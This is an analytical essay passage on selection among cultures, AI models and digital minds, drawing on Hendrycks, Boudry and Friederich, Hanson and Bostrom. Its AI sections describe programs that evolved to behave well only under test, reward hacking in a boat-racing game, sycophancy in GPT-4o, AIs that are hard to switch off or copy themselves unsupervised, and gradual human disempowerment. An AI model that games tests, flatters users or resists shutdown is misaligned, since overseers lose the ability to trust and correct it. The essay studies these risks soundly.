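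In some places foragers kept their land. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports on DNA from 112 people who lived in and around the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. About half of people's ancestry there still came from foragers 3,000 years after forager ancestry had dwindled in most of Europe. The men's paternal lines all came from foragers, while most maternal lines came from farmers, so women from farming communities had probably joined forager ones.

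These communities grew some crops but lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, on land that didn't suit the farming methods of the time. Their ground protected them for over a hundred generations. Then, after about 2500 BCE, newcomers replaced more than 80% of the local ancestry. (A strong advantage for defenders is one of three conditions, along with world government and close coordination between states, that Assadi thinks could let humanity choose its future.)

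Europe may not be typical. Sirak, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes*, report that people there changed how they got food before newcomers arrived.

### How selection on cultures differs from selection on genes

People get their genes from two parents, but they can learn customs from anyone and change them as adults. A custom can therefore spread by imitation, conversion or conquest, as well as by its followers having more children, and how it spreads affects what else spreads with it.

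People who imitate another culture can adopt some parts of it and not others. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, villagers took up the pottery of the Corded Ware culture, which spread across much of Europe after 3000 BCE, but not its style of burial. Conquerors who drive out the previous inhabitants bring their whole culture, including their gods, their marriage rules and their ideas about who should obey whom. These ideas may spread only because the people who hold them grow more food. A gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking, and values can spread in a similar way. The success of farmers therefore does not by itself show that their values contributed to it.

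Some customs do help, even when their followers don't know why. On Hear This Idea, Assadi describes hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to look for caribou. The bones made the choice random, which kept the hunters from returning to favourite places that the caribou would have learned to avoid. But Assadi says we can't know what proportion of such people's beliefs was useful without a list of all of them.

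Cultures also compete in much smaller numbers than genes do, so chance matters more. Suppose a custom gives a society a 55% chance of winning a war against a neighbour that lacks it. Over 1,001 such wars, societies with the custom almost always win the majority, but over 101 they do so only about 84% of the time. Selection can therefore reliably favour slightly better customs among thousands of small societies, but not among a few great powers.

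### Do values follow from how people get energy?

The historian Ian Morris thinks values mostly fit the economy. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that each way of capturing energy favours a certain kind of society, and that societies with suitable values do better than their rivals. Foragers tend to dislike differences of rank and wealth, and often accept violence as a way to settle disputes. People in farming societies mostly think it right for kings to rule subjects and husbands to rule wives. People in societies that burn fossil fuels tend to favour political and sexual equality and are much less tolerant of violence.

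Bowles's work suggests how part of this could happen. If five hunters each have an even chance of coming home with nothing, there is only a 3% chance that all of them fail on the same day, so they benefit from sharing. A drought ruins every farmer in the valley at once, so sharing helps them much less. Bowles also cites experiments among the Mikea people of Madagascar, in which foragers were less patient than farmers. This fits Morris's theory, since farmers have to wait months for their food, but perhaps patient people are more likely to take up farming.

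*Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes how hierarchy and armed conflict increased in successive periods after farming began. The growth of hierarchy supports Morris, but the growth of conflict is harder to interpret, because people may fight more without approving of it more.

Morris's book also includes four replies. The classicist Richard Seaford argues that competition and efficiency are the values of modern capitalism, and that Morris wrongly treats them as equally important in every age. The historian Jonathan Spence thinks Morris's broad categories leave out what people's lives were like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to our values if modern civilisation collapsed.

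The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises a worry much like the evolutionary debunking arguments. Someone might find it hard to keep believing in equality if she thought she believed in it only because it suits an economy that runs on oil. Korsgaard suggests that people may have some ability to recognise what is really valuable, and that power and ideology can distort this ability. Farmers' respect for kings may have been one such distortion.

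The evidence for Morris's theory is weaker than the number of examples suggests. Farming kingdoms conquered and copied one another, so a hundred kingdoms that approved of hierarchy aren't a hundred independent tests. Classical Athens also lived by farming, but its male citizens governed themselves as political equals, although they kept slaves and excluded women. Energy may limit which values can become common without determining which of those values a society adopts.

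### The "dream time"

The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time", because people can hold beliefs and follow customs that would have ruined their ancestors. Assadi explains the idea with a fisherman who barely catches enough to live on. If he is wrong about where the fish are, he will soon have to change his mind, but a well-paid office worker can be wrong about a distant war for decades and never suffer for it.

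Hanson thinks this freedom is temporary. Incomes are rising because economies grow faster than populations, but economic growth can't go on forever if resources are finite and there is a best possible way to do most tasks. If output stopped growing and the population kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would fall to a tenth of its level in about 230 years. But present birth rates give us reason to doubt that population growth will continue.

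Assadi adds a second reason to expect stronger selection. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to spread the best customs. New technology now changes what works before that can happen, which is why people complain that generals always fight the last war.

More recently, Hanson has warned that cultures are drifting into maladaptive values before the dream time ends. The world once had many small peasant cultures, and people who followed harmful customs often went hungry, were defeated or died. Those cultures have merged into nations and, increasingly, into a single global culture. Wealth, peace and medicine now protect people from the results of bad customs, while social movements change norms faster than before. Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign of this drift, and thinks that insular, high-fertility religious groups may eventually take over.

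Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad for a culture's survival and growth, but a maladaptive value can still be worth having. For example, a society that refuses to conquer its neighbours may end up smaller than one willing to do so. His argument also challenges the hope that weak selection leaves people free to choose their values. Wealth gives people room to choose, but their values may instead change through fashion, or through faulty copying like that of Nettle's simulated singers.

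### Institutions that people chose

People have sometimes used that room. Assadi's examples are political constitutions and many features of the world religions, which have lasted even though they don't seem to be the most useful options in competition. In 1787 John Adams, later US president, predicted that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". The US Constitution, drafted that same year, is still in force. Assadi also notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them richer.

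These cases show that deliberate decisions can affect what happens for centuries, but they are weaker evidence about longer periods. We notice the constitutions that lasted and forget most of those that failed. The American constitution may also have survived partly because it helped the country become rich and powerful, in which case competition favoured it. It is also less than 250 years old, and by the estimate above, foragers in Denmark lasted about three times that long after farmers arrived.

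Lasting institutions also depend on judges, teachers and clergy to maintain them, and these people can do little about conquest. Japan's 1889 constitution, which gave sovereignty to the emperor, lasted until Japan lost the Second World War. American occupation officials then drafted a new one, which renounces war, gives sovereignty to the people, and has now lasted longer than the constitution it replaced.

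## AI models that compete for users and developers

Unlike early farmers, who could not have known that they were replacing foraging across most of the world, AI companies know that they are competing, and people have warned them where the competition might lead. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if nobody wants that.

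### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's first premise is that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. There will be many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users need different things. New systems resemble earlier ones, since developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate whatever works. Some designs also spread further than others. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working properly in it. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology.

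The second premise is that competition weakens safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself. It soon played well enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models then picked up abilities their makers hadn't expected, and within days of ChatGPT's release users got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step developers gave up some control in return for better performance. Hendrycks expects this to continue, because a careful developer can lose customers to a careless one.

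Hendrycks's third premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own design at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, and a gene for sparing all cubs would soon become rare. Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to favour systems that seem more useful than they are, that people find hard to switch off, and that gain money and influence. He thinks kinship and reciprocity, which support kindness among people, would do little to protect humans from far more capable AIs.

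He concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish even if some developers build good ones. This could happen quickly, because millions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime.

His definition of selfishness makes the third premise easier to accept than it should be. It doesn't require selfish intent, so an AI that takes over someone's job will often count as selfish, and by the same standard so would a combine harvester. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Even if selection favours "selfish" AIs in this sense, we would need a further argument to expect them to lie or seize power.

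### AI models as domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that breeding meek, obedient dogs does too. In their view, Hendrycks starts from selection in this broad sense but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, release and discard. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. If developers get rid of models that deceive people or try to gain power, those traits make a model less fit.

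AI development also differs from textbook evolution in how designs are inherited and changed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Most animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, and their lineages change in small steps. AI developers borrow ideas from many rivals at once and sometimes replace a whole design. The more they do this, the less a slow build-up of small advantages explains a model's features, and the more the explanation depends on what its engineers were trying to do.

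Boudry and Friederich argue that whether domesticated AI is safe depends on what its breeders want. An army, for example, could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible.

An AI would become feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger if the copies varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners program it to build their successors. Escape alone would not start this process, since most computer viruses spread without mutating and so lack the variation that selection requires. But an escaped AI could still do great damage without evolving.

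### Programs that played dead

A clever AI might hide its faults from the people who decide whether to keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so hiding them can't explain how it became selfish. They add that selection could be responsible only if the deception built up over many generations without developers stopping it, and that no one has given a compelling reason to expect this.

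*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs inside computers. One of them, Charles Ofria, worked with tiny programs that copied themselves. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster so that he could study how they coped with frequent mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

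This worked at first, but then copying rates began to rise. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range that the programs received outside the test. This slowed the improvement but didn't stop it, because programs evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then outbreed its rivals if it passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

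Repeating the test would have reduced the advantage a program could hide, but not eliminated it. A program that performs the tasks half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts, while one that performs them 5% of the time would pass all ten in 60% of attempts.

Ofria's programs were vastly simpler than current AI models and had no awareness of being tested. They also copied themselves, which commercial models don't normally do, so the experiment isn't evidence that current models cheat. But it shows that selection can produce something like deception without any initial selfish motive. It also gives Boudry and Friederich some support, because the breeder won in the end. He could inspect every program and delete any of them, which developers may not always be able to do. A selection criterion favours whatever passes the test, including things that lack the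 quality the test was supposed to detect.

### Hendrycks's remedies

For the same reason, Hendrycks worries that an AI might behave well during tests but not after its developers release it, much as Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road because of software the company had installed. He therefore proposes several safeguards that work together.

One proposal is to give AIs better objectives, because simple ones can backfire. In a boat-racing game, an AI meant to win races scored more points by going in circles and hitting the same three targets, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. An AI that aims to be a good companion could leave people lonelier, and they might then resist switching it off even if it became dangerous.

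To avoid relying on any single aim, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" like Dale and Saad's, but simulated inside one AI. Each moral theory would get seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, for example 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. The delegates would bargain and vote, and the AI would follow the result. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with happier digital beings, but could agree to spare them in return for a promise to make their lives as good as possible.

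He would also add safeguards inside the AI, including constraints against lying, a kind of conscience, and tools that let people inspect its plans. Inspection could catch an AI that behaves well only in tests. But if a developer discards every model whose plans look suspicious, inspection becomes another test, and the developer may end up keeping models whose faults the tools can't detect. It would be safer to reserve some inspection methods for checking models after they have been chosen.

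Finally, Hendrycks wants institutions that encourage cooperation, because a careful developer can't control what others do. He notes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

### Does competition leave any breeder in charge?

Even if every developer chooses its models carefully, customers still choose between developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer, partly because airlines lose customers when they seem careless. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation, although critics had predicted companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors.

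Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich think these problems make AI harder to control but give no particular advantage to selfish systems.

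The comparison with aviation leaves out who gets hurt. Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, but a company that uses a careless AI may harm mostly other people. Suppose a careless model saves the company £10 a day but causes £20 of harm, of which £4 falls on the company. The company gains £6 a day, while society loses £10. If the law makes the company pay for all the harm, the careless model costs it £10 a day more than it saves, so the company has a reason to choose a careful one.

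Boudry and Friederich accept that competition improves safety only if customers, regulations or liability laws reward it. Developers can therefore act as breeders within limits set by the market, but someone else has to ensure that the market rewards the right traits. Otherwise, each developer controls its own models, but competition determines which developers survive.

### What current models inherit

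AI models can inherit traits in several ways. The most exact is through weights, the numbers a network learns during training. A developer can copy these perfectly and then adjust them for a new purpose, which is called fine-tuning. New models can also inherit training data and methods. Training a model on text that another model wrote can pass on some of the other model's habits, even if the two share no weights. A model may have many "parents" of this kind, including models made by its developer's competitors.

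Models vary in size, price, skill and tone, mostly because their developers intend them to. Because so few large developers compete, luck can also affect which traits spread.

Developers that keep their weights private also decide how long each line continues. OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune its models, but it shuts down the fine-tuned versions when it retires the model they come from, so customers can't keep them going. Other developers publish their weights, as Thinking Machines Lab did in July 2026 with a model called Inkling. Anyone who downloads such a model can keep it, change it and share the result. The model still depends on people to copy it, so it isn't feral, but no single breeder controls the line, and a careful user can't stop others from continuing it carelessly.

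OpenAI went through at least ten version numbers from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, an average of at least one new version every eight weeks. This is far slower than the millions of generations in a lifetime that Hendrycks describes. A trait with a 1% advantage needs about 460 generations to spread from half of a population to nearly all of it, which would take about 70 years at OpenAI's pace. Selection can change models quickly only through large advantages, so most of the rapid change so far must come from what engineers decide to build.

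### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to love its warm, relaxed way of talking. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes what happened next. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that it praised plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and a few days later OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

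Some users were very attached to GPT-4o. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports on research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts from when OpenAI first withdrew the model. More than a third of the users treated it as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion.

This fits two of Hendrycks's predictions from 2023. He expected AIs that tell people what they want to hear to spread more easily, and people who depend on an AI for company to resist losing it. Users' affection for GPT-4o was enough to keep it in ChatGPT for another six months, whether or not the model wanted to survive.

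OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Their objection is fair if the figure is used to measure what people want, because a model's popularity depends partly on how easy it is to find.

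GPT-4o's style lasted longer than its place in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that complaints from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people more control over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. A breeder might similarly retire an old dog and look for its temperament in the next litter. GPT-4o was losing the competition if we count only copies of its weights, but its manner of speaking had successors.

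OpenAI made each of these decisions, which supports the comparison with domestication. At times it even overrode its users' choices. In September 2025 people noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model when they had selected GPT-4o. But OpenAI was also responding to outside pressure. Paying customers persuaded it to bring GPT-4o back. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to push out GPT-5.2 after Google launched Gemini 3. Families had also begun to sue the company, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. OpenAI said it retired the model because few people used it, so we can't tell how much the lawsuits mattered.

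OpenAI continued to offer some versions of GPT-4o to software developers, but plans to shut down the main remaining ones on 14 January 2027. According to QbitAI, the model's admirers first wanted it back in ChatGPT, then wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, and some now ask only that OpenAI not delete them. Storing the weights would make retirement reversible, unlike most extinctions in nature, and OpenAI would keep the control over the line that it would have lost by publishing them. The AI company Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

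The same complaints have started with a newer model. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

### When AI builds the next AI

In all of this, people designed the new models. Hendrycks suggests that AIs could eventually design their own successors and create the data to train them. People would then have less influence over how later models behave.

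Such a change could increase variation. A human team may have time to try a few designs, while many AI agents could try thousands and keep the best. The agents' changes would also be educated guesses, unlike random mutations, so more of them should work.

But even a large number of designs could vary little if one model proposes them all. They may share its blind spots, and choosing the best design can't remove a fault that they all have. This bias belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, because it would push every new model in the same direction even if no model had an advantage over another.

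Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new model has a 99% chance of keeping some value that its predecessor had, and nobody restores the value if it is lost. After 100 successors, the chance that it survives is 37%. Releasing 100 successors takes about 15 years at one every eight weeks, which leaves people time to notice and correct the change, but just over three months at one a day.

Hendrycks fears that the AIs with the fewest constraints will improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would control such a process, because an AI far more intelligent than people would probably plan its own successors. They may be right, but their argument is then much less reassuring, because the result would depend on the AI's goals, whereas in domestication people do the selecting.

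### Selection on institutions

People could lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner, because competition also acts on the owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People influence them directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to work and think for them. The paper argues that we usually underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that didn't need human work and thought.

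In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy things because someone needs their work. If AI did nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, businesses would no longer need people as workers, and people would no longer earn the wages they spend as customers. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

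Competition pushes companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for important decisions may be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes AI more likely to replace humans in that job. Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who resists these pressures to eventually lose out to those who don't.

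Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say over the economy. Or they might struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems could use them more profitably. Neither result requires AIs to be selfish, so Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

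This resembles Assadi's account of farming, in which people made sensible local decisions and ended up in a world no one had chosen. But differences in growth alone would take a long time to have this effect. Suppose companies that hand over control to AI grow by 12% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. If the first group starts with 10% of the market, it needs about 240 years to reach 90%. Even at 20% a year, it needs about 50 years.

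The change would probably come much faster than that, because managers would copy successful rivals or hand over control before they fell behind. Their decisions would depend on what they expected competitors to do, and laws that applied to every competitor could change those expectations, an option Stone Age foragers did not have. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws, and they admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

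*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remained bad at some essential kind of work, the people who did that work could still go on strike.

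## Digital minds that can copy themselves

A strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. An employer of digital minds, which run as software, would always have replacements, because it could copy a willing worker as easily as a file. Some digital minds might be AI systems. Others might be uploads, which are emulations of particular human brains. Making an upload would mean scanning a brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, then running a model of it on a computer. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

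Uploads would vary in skill, taste and willingness to work, and each copy would inherit these traits almost perfectly, along with whatever its original had learned. Human children often drop their parents' values, but a copy would start as an adult with its original's values and have no childhood in which others could teach it different ones. It might still change its mind later.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

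Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against trusting evolution to lead somewhere good. The long rise from single cells to thinking beings is weak evidence that it will, because only planets where that rise succeeded have anyone to look back on it. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, everyone who wondered where evolution leads would live on one of the others. A good record so far also would not guarantee that the trend continues.

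In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads gradually replace their own abilities with ones they buy from others. An upload rents arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, and finally an "executive module" that runs its life according to its goals. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners, so they spread. The world could end up full of systems that are more complex than any human brain but have no experiences. Bostrom compares them to corporations, which we don't think feel anything beyond what the people in them feel. He would not mind if software replaced biological humans, as long as the software was conscious.

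Biology offers a partial precedent for how digital minds might specialise. Millidge notes that a bacterium must do nearly everything for itself, while a liver cell can leave most jobs to other cells. He expects minds that join into larger minds to specialise in the same way, and finds this exciting. Bostrom worries that nobody may be left to enjoy the result. He admits that mental modules might work well only when tailored to one another, in bundles about as complex as a human mind, but sees no strong reason to count on this.

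In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but have no fun. People enjoy friendship, jokes, music and sport because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors. In a future economy, the fittest mind might be one that does repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom argues that we have no good grounds for assuming competition won't produce either scenario, though he doesn't predict that it will.

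### Why present comfort may not last

Hanson's "dream time" lasts only while the economy grows faster than the population. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives recent growth rates of about 3% a year for the world economy and just over 1% for population. At those rates, income per person would double roughly every 35 years. He attributes this rise in income partly to the wish for small families and the many years that children take to grow up, which both slow population growth.

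Copying removes the delay of raising children, because a copy is ready to work immediately. It also means that a widespread reluctance to reproduce may not hold back population growth. Suppose that only one upload in 1,000 wants to copy itself, but it and all its copies do so every day. After ten days there are 1,024 of them and 999 of everyone else. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argues that the modern world has changed too fast for human evolution to keep up, and that copying would let evolution catch up.

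Expanding into space would not keep up with this growth. If people spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they reached would grow with the cube of time. After ten years, one more year of expansion would add 33% to the volume. After 100 years it would add 3%, and after 1,000 years 0.3%. A population that doubled every year would keep growing by 100% a year, and even one that grew by 1% a year would be growing faster than the volume after about 300 years.

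Incomes can fall long before anyone runs out of room. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains this with a standard economic model:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which in this model is proportional to output per worker. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1.

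| What grows 1,000-fold | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 63 times as high | 6% of its old level |
| Labour and capital | 501 times as high | 50% of its old level |
| Labour, capital and land | 1,000 times as high | Unchanged |

Better technology could make up the difference. In the second row, it would have to double output from the same inputs. Barnett thinks innovation may keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

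Wages would fall until they were close to the cost of running another mind. If a computer that runs an upload costs £1,000 a year and the upload can earn £5,000, investors will lend money for another copy, and each new copy pushes the wage down. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage should settle at the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra is needed to get two productive minds to compete for the job. If training costs £1 million and serves 10,000 copies, it adds £100 to the cost of each copy.

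When only humans compete for work, the cost of food limits how far wages can fall, because workers who can't afford to eat die and labour becomes scarce. But an upload could live indefinitely on £1,100 a year, a wage on which a human would starve. Paying welfare to every upload would not solve the problem, because unlimited copying would bankrupt the scheme.

### Hanson's "Age of Em"

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of uploads, which Hanson calls ems. He assumes lightly regulated markets and expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours a day, but they would never be hungry or ill and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

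A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. An em that pays for its computer around the clock could stop work for eight hours a day if its hourly wage were 50% above the hourly cost of the computer, but for only 14 minutes if it were 1% above.

Employers could even get around the need for sleep. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) describes a surgeon em whose employer saves a copy after one good night's rest. Each time a copy gets tired, the employer deletes it and starts again from the rested one. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies of this general kind. Ems who regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a party would volunteer for such work, so they would get more jobs and be copied more often than ems who regard it as death.

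Hanson nevertheless expects ems to remain recognisably human. Brains are too complicated for engineers to change much, so ems would probably keep the main human capacities but might have less interest in art, sex or parenting. In his 1994 article he points out that selection would not favour maximum poverty. Uploads that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run, and leisure would survive if it improved their work enough to make up for the time it took.

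The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, roughly one in eight million people alive today. Selection that strong could produce a very unusual society even if nobody altered the copied minds.

Alexander also thinks employers would soon drug and modify ems until they thought about nothing except work. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks keep people productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love helps people maintain useful relationships. He adds that Alexander, who worked full-time as a psychiatrist and also wrote long essays, is the sort of person an em economy would copy.

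Hanson is right that a hard-working life can be a good one. But his reply gives no reason to expect human traits to last once there is a cheaper way to get the work done. The rested surgeon shows how an employer could get the benefit of a break without giving one to the copy that does the work. A reader of Hanson's post also points out that an em doing the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, so there would be plenty of money for research into such changes.

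Hanson and Bostrom's disagreement is also partly about timing. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two, though an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as a thousand years or more. He makes no long-term promises about what follows. He also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. Since he wrote, AI models have advanced much faster than brain emulation, and the complexity of the human brain would not limit how AI that isn't based on it could be changed.

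Hanson says most ems would think it good to be an em. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he objects to people who see little value in lives near subsistence, since nearly all animals and most humans until recent centuries lived that way. But the ems' approval would be weak evidence that they had chosen their values freely. Each might sincerely endorse a life of work after careful reflection, because investors had paid to copy people who would endorse it.

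### How quickly a more relaxed mind loses ground

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and the activities people value for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". Suppose they start as half the population and their rivals have a 1% advantage, which, as in the earlier examples, takes about 460 generations to reduce them to 1%. In that time the ratio of rivals to eudaemonic agents rises from 1 to 99:

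ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 462 generations.

With a 10% advantage, it takes about 48.

| Rivals' advantage | Generations | Copying once a year | Copying once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 462 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 48 | 48 years | 7 weeks |

Digital minds that take an hour off in a ten-hour day could be at a disadvantage of about 10% to those that don't, if growth depends on earnings and resting doesn't make them more productive. A society would have decades to notice the problem and act if the minds copied themselves yearly, but it might have less time than a parliament usually needs to pass a law if they did so daily.

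These figures don't show whether eudaemonic agents die out. Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". In the first, rivals take over the resources that eudaemonic agents need, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive but become a smaller and smaller part of the world. For example, if the number of eudaemonic agents stays at 1,000 while 1,000 rivals grow by 10% per generation, there are about 97,000 rivals after 48 generations, and the eudaemonic agents make up about 1% of the population.

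Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. That follows if we judge the future against how much good it could have contained. For someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to live well, a shrinking share is much less bad than extinction.

### Could play and consciousness survive?

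Competition hasn't removed every trait or activity that seems useless. Peacocks grow enormous tails, and people dance, joke and throw parties. One explanation is costly signalling. A weak peacock can't sustain a huge tail, so a peahen can take the tail as evidence of health. If future minds also had to prove their abilities, art and play might survive as ways to do it.

Bostrom has three replies. First, many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be less wasteful ways to prove something. Lenders look at bank statements instead of expensive watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly. Third, many of these displays aren't worth preserving. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

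The first reply is the weakest, because people also show off to employers, friends and allies. Hanson expects ems to show off too, though less than we do, since they would be poorer and would already know one another's copies well. The second reply is much harder to answer. A signal has to be hard to fake, but it needn't be hard for someone telling the truth to send, so an honest mind would save money by choosing the audit. And even if songs survived as signals, the minds that composed them wouldn't have to enjoy them.

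Consciousness would make a poor signal, because a program can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Consciousness is more likely to survive if intelligence requires it or produces it automatically. If a mind is conscious because of the way its parts work together, a faithful upload of a human brain would be conscious, but an upload that had replaced most of those parts with rented modules might not be.

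The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent AI might not be conscious, since it would find everything easy and could act without conscious effort, as people do with skills they have mastered. Competition weakens this argument, because very intelligent minds would have very intelligent rivals, and a chess master who can beat a beginner almost without thinking still has to concentrate against an equal. However, we don't know whether solving hard problems requires consciousness. Selection can act only on what minds do and the resources they use, so unconscious minds would spread if they did the same work with fewer resources.

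### Does competition preserve variety?

Millidge doubts that competition would leave only one kind of mind. Plankton compete fiercely in seawater that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. One reason he gives is that energy used for one ability isn't available for another, so no species can be best at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, and when one becomes very common, others evolve to counter it.

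The last of these is an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. Suppose minds of type A leave 10% more copies than type B when A is very rare and 10% fewer when nearly every mind is A, with the advantage falling steadily in between. A spreads until it makes up half the population, then stops. If it rises above half by chance, selection brings it back down.

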